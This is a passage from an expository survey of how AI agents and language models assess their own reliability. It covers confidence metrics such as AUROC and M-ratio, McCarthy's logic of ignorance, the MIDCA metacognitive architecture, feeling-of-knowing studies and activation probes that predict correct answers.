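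Traub and colleagues object that the area gives too much weight to confident failures. With ten tasks, a failure on the most confident one adds 0.29 to the area and a failure on the least confident adds 0.01. They propose dividing the accepted failures by all the tasks, including those the agent declined. If *s* is the agent's success rate, the area under the new curve is:

½(1 − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)(1 − AUROC)

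This gives 0.18 for the two-level agent and 0.30 for the constant ones. An agent that succeeded on nine tasks in ten, with the same confidence in all of them, would score 0.05. Its confidence would not indicate which tasks it would fail, but this would matter less because it would fail so seldom. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two equally accurate models, one has the better ROC curve at every point if and only if it also has the better risk-coverage curve. Comparing models by AUROC can mislead when their accuracy differs.

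*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four small language models on factual questions and measured their confidence by the probability they gave to the words of their answers. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7 to 80.1 per cent for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 was still the more accurate of the two, but it gained less from selecting answers by confidence.

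All these scores also depend on marking the answers correctly. In earlier versions of the paper, Cacioli reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. He withdrew this claim after finding that his automatic marker often rejected correct answers when they appeared inside longer sentences. It had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's. Marking is easier to get right in the blocks world, because a program with the right rules can check every plan exactly.

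### Why easier tasks make an agent look more self-aware

AUROC has a further problem as a measure of self-assessment. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a block's top is flat or rounded, using a noisy measurement of its curvature. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, assumes that the measurements for each shape follow a bell curve. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). Researchers can estimate it from the agent's answers:

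*d′* = z(share of rounded tops called rounded) − z(share of flat tops called rounded)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The agent answers "rounded" if the measurement is above the midpoint between the averages, and its confidence increases with the distance from that midpoint.

If *d′* is 3 and both shapes are equally common, about 93 per cent of the answers are right. Noise rarely pushes a measurement far past the midpoint, so the few errors tend to come with low confidence, and the AUROC is about 0.90. If *d′* is 1, about 69 per cent of the answers are right, confident errors are more common, and the AUROC is about 0.66. The agent uses its measurement perfectly in both cases. If *d′* is 0, the agent is right only by chance, and the measurement can't be used to distinguish its correct answers from its errors.

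The *meta-d′* measure corrects for this by working backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the value of *d′* that an ideal agent would need in order to produce ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as the observed ones do. Dividing it by the actual *d′* gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-*d′* ÷ *d′*

If the answers show a *d′* of 3 but the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal agent with a *d′* of 2, the M-ratio is 0.67, and a third of the evidence behind the answers is missing from the ratings. An M-ratio can exceed 1 if the agent receives more evidence after it answers, for example by measuring the block again.

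*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people. From the hardest to the easiest version of a task, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations and meta-*d′* by 2.47. The M-ratio, which divides meta-*d′* by *d′*, fell by only 0.18, so the division slightly overcorrects for task difficulty. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person. Even with 400 trials, the M-ratios of the same people on different days had a correlation of only 0.42, so small differences between M-ratios are unreliable.

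### The M-ratio of language models

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the measure to three language models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 texts per model, and the other two used 10,000 each.

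| Task | Model | *d′* | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

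Every M-ratio was below 1, so the ratings never reflected all the evidence behind the answers. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second, but its M-ratio hardly changed. This means the AUROC fell mainly because GPT-5 had weaker evidence on the second task, not because it used that evidence less well in its ratings.

The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio. The AUROC matters more to someone deciding which answers to accept, because it reflects how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether self-assessment can improve without first improving the model's task performance.

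Servajean and Servajean also tested control, rather than monitoring, by checking whether the models became more cautious when one kind of error had serious consequences.

The measure is hard to extend to planning because it was designed for choices between two answers, and a planner can go wrong in many ways. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can still apply it by relabelling open-ended answers as "correct" and "incorrect", though its assumptions may then fail. Cacioli argues that this relabelling forces the M-ratio close to 1 regardless of how good the ratings are. He instead measures how much the ratings reduce uncertainty about correctness, as a fraction of the total uncertainty. That fraction would be 1 for the two-level agent and 0 for the constant ones. His measure works for any kind of task, but it doesn't remove the advantage of an easier task, and in his data it ranked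 the models in the same order as AUROC.

### Before, during and after an attempt

Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity being rated as the probability that an agent built on a given model will succeed, given the information available at the time. The same agent's rating can therefore change as its information changes. In their tests, one agent did the programming and a separate agent, built on the same model, did the rating.

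| When | What the rating agent could see | What the rating can be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The task and the existing code, without running or changing it | Deciding whether to attempt the task, or to give it to someone else |
| During | The work so far, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps | Stopping a failing attempt early or calling for help |
| After | The task and the proposed change | Accepting the result or sending it to a human reviewer |

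Ratings given before and after an attempt also have different targets. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give both, matching the first to how likely the model is to solve the question and the second to whether its particular answer is correct. Suppose an agent succeeds on 7 of 10 attempts at the same blocks-world task. The best rating beforehand is 0.7 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. After each attempt, an agent that examined its plan carefully could in principle give 1 to the seven good plans and 0 to the three bad ones, for a Brier score of zero. A poor score beforehand may therefore reflect chance rather than poor self-assessment, so some tests separate the difficulty of the task from what happens in a single attempt.

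*Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a simple way to collect a model's confidence ratings before and after it solves a problem. The model first estimates its chance of solving the problem. It then solves the problem in response to a prompt that doesn't mention confidence. Finally, it sees the question with its own answer and gives a second rating.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ratings made after an attempt usually had better calibration and AUROC than ratings made before it. The gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can expose difficulties that are not apparent from the question. In programming, Kaddour and colleagues found that the later ratings tended to be slightly worse. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 100 tasks, these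 differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the finished code must have misled the reviewers, perhaps by looking plausible, since a reviewer that learned nothing from it could have kept its earlier rating.

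## First view: the agent should keep an explicit model of its own reasoning

An agent with a confidence rating of 0.2 for its plan can tell that the plan will probably fail, but not whether the cause is a missing fact, a wrong rule or a poor strategy. Supporters of explicit self-models want the agent to diagnose the fault as well as notice it, so they give it a description of its own knowledge and reasoning that it can reason about in the same way it reasons about objects such as blocks.

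A computer program seems well placed to keep a model of its own reasoning. In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), the AI pioneer John McCarthy observed that programs can be much more self-aware than people, because a program can read every component of its machine's state and memory. People have only introspection, which Nelson and Narens treated as a distorting instrument.

### How an agent can infer that it does not know

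McCarthy imagined a robot that stores everything it knows as sentences in a logical language. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), he considered how it could tell whether it knows someone's telephone number. If the number is in memory, or the robot has a procedure for getting it, ordinary deduction is enough to show that it does. Inferring that it does *not* know the number is harder, because the robot may have failed to deduce the number only because it stopped too soon.

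What the robot needs to show is that its knowledge is consistent with either answer. If *T* is everything it knows and *p* is some claim, then:

*T* leaves *p* open if *T* + *p* is consistent and *T* + not-*p* is consistent

If *T* implied *p*, adding not-*p* would produce a contradiction, and the same goes for the opposite case.

Suppose an agent knows that C sits on A, that A and B stand on the table, and that C is clear. It also knows that there is a fourth block, D, but hasn't seen where D is. If D is on the table, B is clear, and if D is on B, B is covered. Both arrangements fit everything the agent knows, so it can conclude that it doesn't know whether B is clear and that it has to look, because more thinking won't help. An agent that made the closed-world assumption could not reach this conclusion.

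With four blocks, writing out the two arrangements settles the question. A robot with broad general knowledge *T* cannot use *T* alone to prove that a sentence does not follow from it. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so such a proof would also prove *T* consistent, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory rich enough to include arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy instead used relative consistency, as Gödel had in set theory. The robot shows only that *if* its knowledge is consistent, it stays consistent when *p* is added, and also when not-*p* is added. For a telephone number, one could take any situation that fits *T* and change the last digit. If nothing else in *T* depends on that digit, the altered situation also fits *T*.

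In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), McCarthy wanted a robot to recognize when its memory could not settle a question, so that it would look for the information elsewhere. He expected this to happen often. No program of the time had all the self-knowledge he described, though some had parts of it.

McCarthy's method detects gaps in knowledge but not errors. If a robot's rules wrongly imply that a block will stay on a rounded top, the robot can prove it will, so the method won't report the question as open.

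This approach can also be slow. Morbini and Schubert (2006) object in *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference* that it can be arbitrarily difficult, or even impossible, to show that a sentence doesn't follow from a body of knowledge, whereas people can tell almost instantly whether they know something. They propose that an agent should count as knowing only what it can retrieve with very little inference. By this standard, most educated people know that Egypt is nearer the equator than Finland is, but not that 28 is the sum of its proper divisors, although they could work that out.

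This makes ignorance quick to check, but the agent must then decide whether further thought is worthwhile. McCarthy's test case was whether Bill Clinton is sitting down at this moment. Most people know straight away that reasoning won't answer this. Morbini and Schubert suggest that people try to sketch a plan for finding out and have no ideas. People also know that posture changes unpredictably, so only observation or a live report could help. Thinking does occasionally help. Suppose a mathematician at an event with Clinton tells you by telephone that he is sitting if and only if the square root of 123,454,321 is a whole number containing a 1. You can then work out that he is sitting, because the root is 11,111.

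### "If it were true, I would know it"

People can often go further and treat their own lack of knowledge as evidence about the world. If asked whether pigs have wings, few would recall ever having learned that they don't. They may reason as follows:

1. If pigs had wings, I would know it.
2. I don't know that pigs have wings.
3. Therefore pigs don't have wings.

The first premise is a *completeness assumption*, which states that the agent's knowledge has no gaps in some area. The closed-world assumption in PDDL is the most sweeping version, since it covers every fact that the language can express. Morbini and Schubert consider such blanket assumptions unrealistic and propose narrower ones that an agent could defend. One covers only the major body parts of familiar kinds of animal. EPILOG, the reasoning program in which they tested the idea, used this assumption to answer that pigs have no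 wings. The assumption would not let an agent conclude that pigs have no appendix, which is easy to overlook, or that thrips have no wings, since few people know much about these insects.

For events, the assumption must also cover the agent's senses and memory. Someone who doesn't remember the telephone ringing in the last ten minutes can infer that it didn't ring if she was awake, within earshot and able to hear, and if she would still remember the sound. The inference isn't certain, because the telephone might have been faulty and rung too softly. Morbini and Schubert therefore propose giving such conclusions a probability, although EPILOG gave its answer about pigs a probability of 1.

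McCarthy's notes of 2004 contain a formula of the same kind for a machine with a battery:

for every situation *s*: LowBattery(*s*) → Aware(LowBattery(*s*))

A machine that knows this formula and is not aware of a low battery can infer that its battery isn't low. If it learns that its sensor is broken, it should believe the formula's negation and stop drawing the inference. But if the sensor fails without any sign, the machine will keep believing the formula and be confidently wrong. It can't confirm the formula by consulting the sensor, because the formula is a claim about that same sensor.

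*Circumscriptive Ignorance* formalises an inference from a related premise, that only limited information, resources or strategies are available. If none of them yields an answer, the agent concludes that it doesn't know the answer.

People adjust the strength of such inferences to the person and the subject. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) had 14 students rate how likely it was that a character had experienced something, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). One character was a niece who might have seen a robin.

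| What the students knew about the character | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing about whether the character remembered the experience | 1.26 |
| A novice in the subject did not remember it | −0.10 |
| An expert in the subject did not remember it | −1.46 |

Forgetting also had a larger effect when the experience was memorable. For memorable items the average fell from 2.39 to −0.97, and for less memorable ones from 0.12 to −0.59. The experiment measured how people draw the inference but could not test its accuracy, because the scenarios had no true answers. How people judge their own expertise is also unclear. Gentner and Collins suspected that people notice how many similar facts come to mind, but a second experiment ruled this out. An artificial agent would need some other basis for its completeness assumptions, and so far its designer has usually had to supply those assumptions.

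### MIDCA's two cycles

These inferences concern what an agent knows, but the same approach can be applied to how it reasons. McCarthy thought a robot needed to keep a journal of physical and intellectual events so that it could refer back to its past beliefs, observations and actions. The metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, or MIDCA, keeps such a journal and uses it to find faults in its own thinking. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of MIDCA in which every part of the process works.

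MIDCA has a cycle for dealing with the world and a second cycle, with the same structure, for dealing with the first.

| Phase | Cognitive cycle (object level) | Metacognitive cycle (meta-level) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive or Monitor | Observes the world | Reads the record of recent reasoning |
| Interpret | Detects and explains surprises in the world, and sets goals | Detects and explains surprises in the reasoning, and sets goals for changing it |
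| Evaluate | Drops goals that the agent has achieved | Does the same for meta-level goals |
| Intend | Chooses which goals to pursue | Chooses which meta-level goals to pursue |
| Plan | Finds actions that would change the world | Finds steps that would change the reasoning |
| Act or Control | Carries out the next action | Carries out the next step |

A complete metacognitive cycle runs after each phase of the cognitive one, so MIDCA checks its planning before it acts on the plan.

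The record of reasoning, called the trace, alternates between mental states and mental actions:

trace = ⟨*s*₀, *α*₁, *s*₁, *α*₂, *s*₂, …⟩

A mental state is a list of seven items: the current goal, the agenda of other goals, the current plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies the agent has detected, any explanations it has produced, and its last action. A mental action is one of eight processes, including Plan and Explain, that read or change these items. According to the software's manual, *MIDCA, Version 1.4* (Dannenhauer, Brown and colleagues), the program builds the trace by recording what each module receives and produces. The agent therefore doesn't have to recall or reconstruct its reasoning, as a person would have to.

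MIDCA also has a self-model, which resembles an action model. In place of γ it has its own transition function, ω, which gives the mental state that should follow a mental action:

ω(mental state, mental action) = next mental state

This produces *metacognitive expectations*, each a triple of the state before, the mental process, and the state after. For example, if there is a goal in memory and the Plan process runs, there should be a plan in memory afterwards. An expectation about the world has the same form but a different subject.

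| | About the world | About reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before | C is clear and sits on A, and the hand is empty | Memory contains a goal |
| Process | Unstack C from A | Plan |
| Expected afterwards | The hand is holding C | Memory contains a plan |
| Possible causes of failure | The block slipped, or the rule for unstacking is wrong | The planner lacked a fact, a rule, a good strategy or enough time |

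If an agent had lost the fact clear(B), its planner would return nothing. This would violate the expectation about reasoning, so the agent would discover that something was wrong before moving a block. The faulty plan to stack C on itself would still satisfy this expectation, because the planner would have produced a plan.

When an expectation about reasoning fails, MIDCA can adopt one of three kinds of meta-level goal: to switch to another reasoning method, change the goals it is pursuing, or learn something new. MIDCA has to work out which kind suits the failure, because switching planners, for example, would not help the agent that had lost clear(B).

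### From a dead plant to a better rule

Cox and colleagues illustrate this with a robot gardener that has to kill invasive plants with herbicide while preserving the native ones. The robot's rule for spraying includes only the effect on the cell it aims at, but the herbicide also kills plants in adjacent cells.

The robot sprays an invasive plant, and a native plant next to it dies. This violates an expectation about the world, because the rule implied that the native plant would survive. The Interpret phase looks for an explanation and finds none. If the robot had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, that would have explained the death, and the robot would have adopted the goal of stopping the gardener from doing it again.

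Only the second failure matters at the meta-level. MIDCA expects that if memory contains a discrepancy and the Explain process runs, an explanation will follow. The trace contains a discrepancy but no explanation, so the agent now has a failure in its own reasoning to explain.

MIDCA searches a library of *meta-explanation patterns*, stored accounts of why reasoning fails. One of them applies when the Interpret phase could not explain the loss of a native plant. The pattern lists three causes that together account for the failure: the robot sprayed, no other agent was nearby, and the robot's knowledge of spraying is incomplete. MIDCA then sets itself the goal of removing the third cause by learning a better rule.

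A standard planning program, Fast Downward, turns this goal into a plan with one step, called "perform learning". Like any blocks-world action, the step has preconditions. There must be a discrepancy, and the rule must be out of date and have caused it. To carry out the step, MIDCA gives examples from the failed plans to FOIL, an algorithm that learns if-then rules. If the dead plant was directly north of the target, FOIL infers that spraying a cell has the same effect as spraying the cell to its north. MIDCA adds this effect to the spray rule and resumes gardening. It then accounts for the danger to northern neighbours when it plans, and it can learn about other directions from later accidents.

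The example also offers an answer to a question that Cox had left open. When something unexpected happens, an agent has to decide whether to change the world or its own beliefs. *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (Cox, 2005) describes INTRO, an agent that hears a creature scream, infers that the creature is hungry and plans to feed it. Cox asked how INTRO could know that its understanding of screaming was not at fault. It couldn't, because he had programmed it always to change the world. MIDCA acts on an explanation of the surprise if it can find one, and otherwise suspects its own knowledge.

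### What the herbicide experiments measured

Cox and colleagues tested the robot on a 10 by 10 grid, with all the plants in a square garden in the middle. The ratio of native to invasive plants was 3 to 1 in one experiment and 3 to 2 in the other. Each experiment had 2,000 trials, with 100 random gardens for each number of goals from 1 to 20. They compared MIDCA with a standard planning agent that sprayed every invasive plant regardless of its neighbours.

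MIDCA achieved a larger share of its goals in both experiments, and both agents did worse as the number of goals increased. With the 75 to 25 ratio, MIDCA's median was well above the standard agent's at both 10 and 20 goals, and at 20 goals its results varied much less. The advantage was smaller with the 60 to 40 ratio. Cox and colleagues attribute this to fewer native plants standing next to invasive ones, which left fewer plants for the better rule to save. Even a perfect rule could not achieve every goal. In one of their examples, an invasive plant stood at the edge of the garden beside a native one, and the robot could not kill the invasive plant without killing the native one.

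The results show that a robot with a more accurate spray rule does better, but not how much the monitoring contributed. The standard agent had no self-model, but it also could not learn or reject a harmful goal. A hypothetical third robot with no trace or metacognitive expectations, that ran FOIL whenever a plant died unexpectedly, might have learned the same rule from the same accidents.

Cox and colleagues consider such a comparison problematic. They regard learning in pursuit of an explicit goal as itself metacognitive, so there is no clean way to remove the metacognition and keep the learning. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a designer still needs to know whether the extra cycle is worth building. A garden with a second gardener would be a better test. The simple learner would attribute deaths caused by the other gardener to its own herbicide and might learn false rules, while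 MIDCA should learn only from deaths it could not otherwise explain. The experiments had only one gardening agent, so this advantage could not appear.

The number of goals also increased as the robot gained experience. By the time it reached the 20-goal problems, it had already learned the complete rule. Comparing small and large problems therefore mixes the effects of difficulty and practice.

### Handing over a goal before planning

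The robot gardener learns only after it has lost a plant. Cox and colleagues also describe *anticipatory metacognition*, in which an agent predicts that its reasoning will fail and avoids the attempt. The agent makes this prediction from the goal alone, before it has a plan, which differs from checking a finished plan for weak points.

The process begins when the object level suspends a goal, for instance because the agent lacks the physical resources for it. The meta-level treats the suspended goal as a sign that planning would fail. It then picks a suitable agent to take over the goal, based on what the other agents know, what they can do and what goals they already have. The first agent then has to ask for help, explain why and perhaps negotiate. For example, a robot with too little herbicide for all its targets could pass some of them to another agent.

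This is close to what people want from self-assessment, since it prevents the failed attempt, but it works only if the agent recognises the problem in time. A shortage of herbicide is easy to detect, because the robot can compare the amount it has with the number of targets. But if its spray rule were faulty, the robot would regard the goal as easy and have no reason to suspend it. *Computational Metacognition* only sketches goal delegation and leaves the experimental evidence to a separate paper.

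### What the designer has to supply

MIDCA can diagnose a fault only if somebody has prepared for it. Preparing the expectations need not take much work, because one like "Planning should produce a plan" applies equally to blocks and gardens. Dannenhauer and colleagues list just two expectations of this general kind in version 1.4. The explanations take more work. In that version, both the explanations and the step that turned them into goals were simple and hand-engineered. The 2021 version retrieves its explanations from a library, but the pattern in the herbicide example already mentions native plants, spraying and incomplete knowledge of spraying, so its designer must have foreseen that the spray rule might be faulty. FOIL discovered the missing effect from experience, but only because the designer had suspected a fault there. The designer also supplied the word for adjacent cells, without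 which FOIL could not have stated the effect, just as the block-stacking agent's rules could not mention shape.

A more serious weakness is that the test for a faulty rule checks only whether an explanation exists, so a false explanation will pass. Suppose the robot's own herbicide kills a native plant while another gardener is spraying nearby, and the robot blames the gardener. Its Explain process has produced an explanation as expected, so the meta-level finds nothing wrong. The spray rule stays the same, and the robot sets out to stop the gardener, who did no harm. The more explanations the robot can draw on, the more often this could happen. Requiring the explanation to be *true* would solve the problem, but the trace contains only what the robot observed and concluded, so the robot would need evidence from outside it, such as whether plants still died on days when the gardener was away.

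Relying on failure is easier to defend. A robot can lose a few plants while it learns without serious harm, and some failures, such as failing to find a plan, waste only time. But an expectation that fails only after the damage is done is of little use to an agent whose first mistake could be irreversible. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent under severe time pressure might do better to use its computing power on the task than on reasoning about its own reasoning.

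Although MIDCA gives metacognition a separate cycle, they allow that it could instead be an aspect of ordinary cognition. Morbini and Schubert (2008) argue in *Metareasoning as an Integral Part of Commonsense and Autocognitive Reasoning* that metareasoning and ordinary reasoning need not occupy different levels.

### Later architectures

MIDCA is one of many systems built on similar ideas. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) found 36 systems that record their own past processing. Designers have used these records to help systems find the causes of errors, set learning goals, escape from loops and avoid repeating work on familiar problems.

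Nolte and colleagues use an example to show why a record of reasoning can be more useful than a record of results. A household robot plans to wash the laundry and hang it outside because the forecast is sunny. If the forecast changes to rain, a robot that has recorded its reasons can find the decisions that depended on sunshine and change only those. From a log of successful and unsuccessful laundry days, it could learn that rain is bad for drying, but not which parts of today's schedule to revise.

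According to the same review, many designers drew on human psychology rather than on earlier systems, and so kept reinventing the same things. The field also has no shared benchmarks, so it is hard to know whether one architecture detects more of its own errors than another, or whether any of them would beat a much simpler monitor.

In some recent systems, people don't have to write every expectation by hand. Shakarian describes *error detection rules*, which a program learns from data. In one case, researchers trained many additional neural networks on the same task as the main one, and the program learned which networks' disagreement with the main network indicated that the main network was wrong. People can read these rules, as they can MIDCA's expectations. But the rules mostly examine a network's answers rather than the steps that led to them, so they don't provide some of the diagnosis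 that the explicit model was meant to provide. Shakarian also cites a theorem about systems that assign several labels to each item. It shows that even a very accurate error detector may not make such a system more accurate if the only remedy is to change the label.

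## Second view: the agent can read its reliability from internal signals

MIDCA monitors its reasoning with a second cycle, and its designer has to foresee what might go wrong. On the second view, much of this is unnecessary because an agent's ordinary processing already produces signs of trouble, such as a failed memory search or an answer that comes to mind only faintly. The agent can use these signs as evidence about its reliability.

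### Metacognition without a separate module

Researchers drew the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus description of human-like minds, from existing computer models of thought. Its central part, working memory, holds the agent's goals and its picture of the current situation. Long-term memories hold facts and procedures. At each step of reasoning, the procedures use the contents of working memory to select one action, such as retrieving a fact or moving an arm.

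The original Common Model of Cognition covered only routine thinking about a task. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) adds three things so that the agent can also think about its own thinking.

| Addition | What it contains | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Process-state buffers | The current state of each module, such as a failed retrieval, low confidence, part of an answer, or a sense that an answer is available | Notice a problem as it arises |
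| Episodic memory | The contents of working memory at earlier times | Go back over its reasoning |
| Hypothetical states | Imagined past or future situations, marked so that the agent doesn't confuse them with reality | Try out actions without taking them |

One example is the game Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word. The agent searches its memory for a word that fits the letters it has, and finds "tripe". A buffer shows that the word is uncommon. The agent then searches episodic memory for a game in which "tripe" was the answer. It finds none, perhaps because memories of hundreds of other games interfere, but the buffer shows that the word is very familiar. The agent can think of no other reason why such an uncommon word would be familiar, so it concludes that "tripe" was probably a previous answer and discards it.

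The agent infers the fact it was looking for from how the two searches went, without ever retrieving it. This inference can fail. For example, an agent that had recently read a recipe for tripe would find the word familiar because of the recipe and might discard a good guess.

In another example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, closing the door after each item and opening it again for the next. Its instructor tells it to improve. The robot replays the task from episodic memory, notices that it keeps returning to the same situation, and imagines having just stored an item with others still waiting. It then learns not to close the door while items remain.

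Laird and colleagues contrast their proposal with systems like MIDCA, which place special modules on top of ordinary cognition. In their view, thinking about one's reasoning differs from thinking about blocks only in its subject, so the same procedures, memories and learning mechanisms can serve both, and the agent can switch quickly between them. When an agent built on Soar or Sigma, two existing architectures, can't choose an action, the architecture automatically describes the impasse in working memory, and the agent starts to reason about it. Once the agent has learned what to do, neither the impasse nor the extra reasoning occurs again.

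The proposal also limits what the agent can inspect. McCarthy thought programs had an advantage over people because they could read every part of their own memory. Laird and colleagues give up this advantage and let the agent reason only about what has reached working memory. They accept a less complete view of the agent's knowledge in return for efficiency and a better fit with theories of human memory.

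This restriction matters when a rule is wrong. A buffer that showed only whether the agent had selected an action would not reveal the faulty stacking rule. MIDCA's expectation that planning should produce a plan has the same limitation. Laird and colleagues offer worked examples rather than experiments, so the evidence that internal signals are informative has to come from elsewhere.

### The feeling of knowing

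One signal they list is the *feeling of knowing*, the sense that one knows something one can't currently recall. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s by comparing people's predictions with their later performance on memory tests. Koriat (1993) writes that these predictions are typically better than chance but far from perfect.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, concluded that the feeling of knowing an answer initially depends on familiarity with the terms of the question, not on partly recalling the answer. On their account, the feeling involves a different process from knowing the answer and can arise before the answer does.

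Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the two explanations experimentally in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. People learned pairs of words and later had to recall the second word from the first. For some pairs, they generated the second word themselves instead of reading it, which made it easier to recall. For half the pairs, they also rated the pleasantness of the first word beforehand, which made it more familiar.

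| What the experimenters changed | Effect on recall | Effect on feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| People generated the second word | Increased | None |
| People had already rated the first word | None | Increased |

In a third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, exposure to either the question's terms or the answer strengthened the feeling of knowing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity influences this feeling first, and that the information that comes to mind contributes later, only if the question is familiar enough.

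A feeling of knowing that comes from the question is partly independent of the knowledge it is about. A person with a wrong answer in memory doesn't use that answer to produce the early feeling, whereas Roxanne used her gauge's reading to confirm that same reading. The feeling is also fast, which may help explain Morbini and Schubert's observation that people can tell almost instantly whether they know something.

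But because of this independence, anything that makes the question more familiar can strengthen the feeling without adding knowledge. In the blocks world, a familiarity signal would be useful when the agent met its first pyramid, but much less useful for rounded tops. The agent has already stacked blocks on rounded tops 20 times, so they are familiar even though its rule for them is still wrong.

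### Predicting success before an answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues studied two similar judgements that language models make. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, which researchers read off after giving the model that answer to judge. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question.

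Kadavath and colleagues also trained extra components to predict uncertainty. One was a probe that *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes as similar to its own. Other researchers could not easily repeat Kadavath and colleagues' work because the models were proprietary and the code was not public. *No Answer Needed* used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

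A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then let the model answer and marked the result. Their probe compares the average activations before correct and wrong answers:

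*w* = average before correct answers − average before wrong answers

score(*h*) = (*h* − *m*) · *w* ÷ |*w*|

Here *h* is the activation for a new question and *m* is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before correct answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. Then *w* is (2, 0) and *m* is (2, 1). A new activation of (2.5, 4) has a score of 0.5, slightly on the correct side. The second number doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both averages.

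They trained the probe only on trivia questions, then applied it to other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
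| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The activations usually contained more information about success than the models expressed. Training the probe on 160 examples gave fairly stable results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. A classifier given only the text of the question did slightly better than the probe on trivia in most models, but generally worse on new subjects.

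The failure on word problems counts against a single, general signal of correctness. Probes trained on one of the smaller datasets worked reasonably well on that dataset, but mostly used unrelated directions in activation space. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think some of these probes picked up cues specific to the dataset. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model's activations represent.

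Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt demanded an answer. Those questions scored even lower than the ones on which the model guessed wrongly, so the direction may reflect confidence more than correctness. One of the most confident errors was a near miss that gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on mathematics from probes trained on mathematical problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the problem. But for another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the probe became less informative as the model reasoned for longer.

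| Reasoning effort | Success rate | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.866 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 0.914 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that the information is still there in a more tangled form. This is less certain because, when they tried to predict the share of attempts that would succeed, the non-linear probe did much worse than the linear one at high effort (a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40). A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that the probe reads the activations before the reasoning starts, so it misses what the model works out later. The activations also tracked how hard people find a problem (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64).

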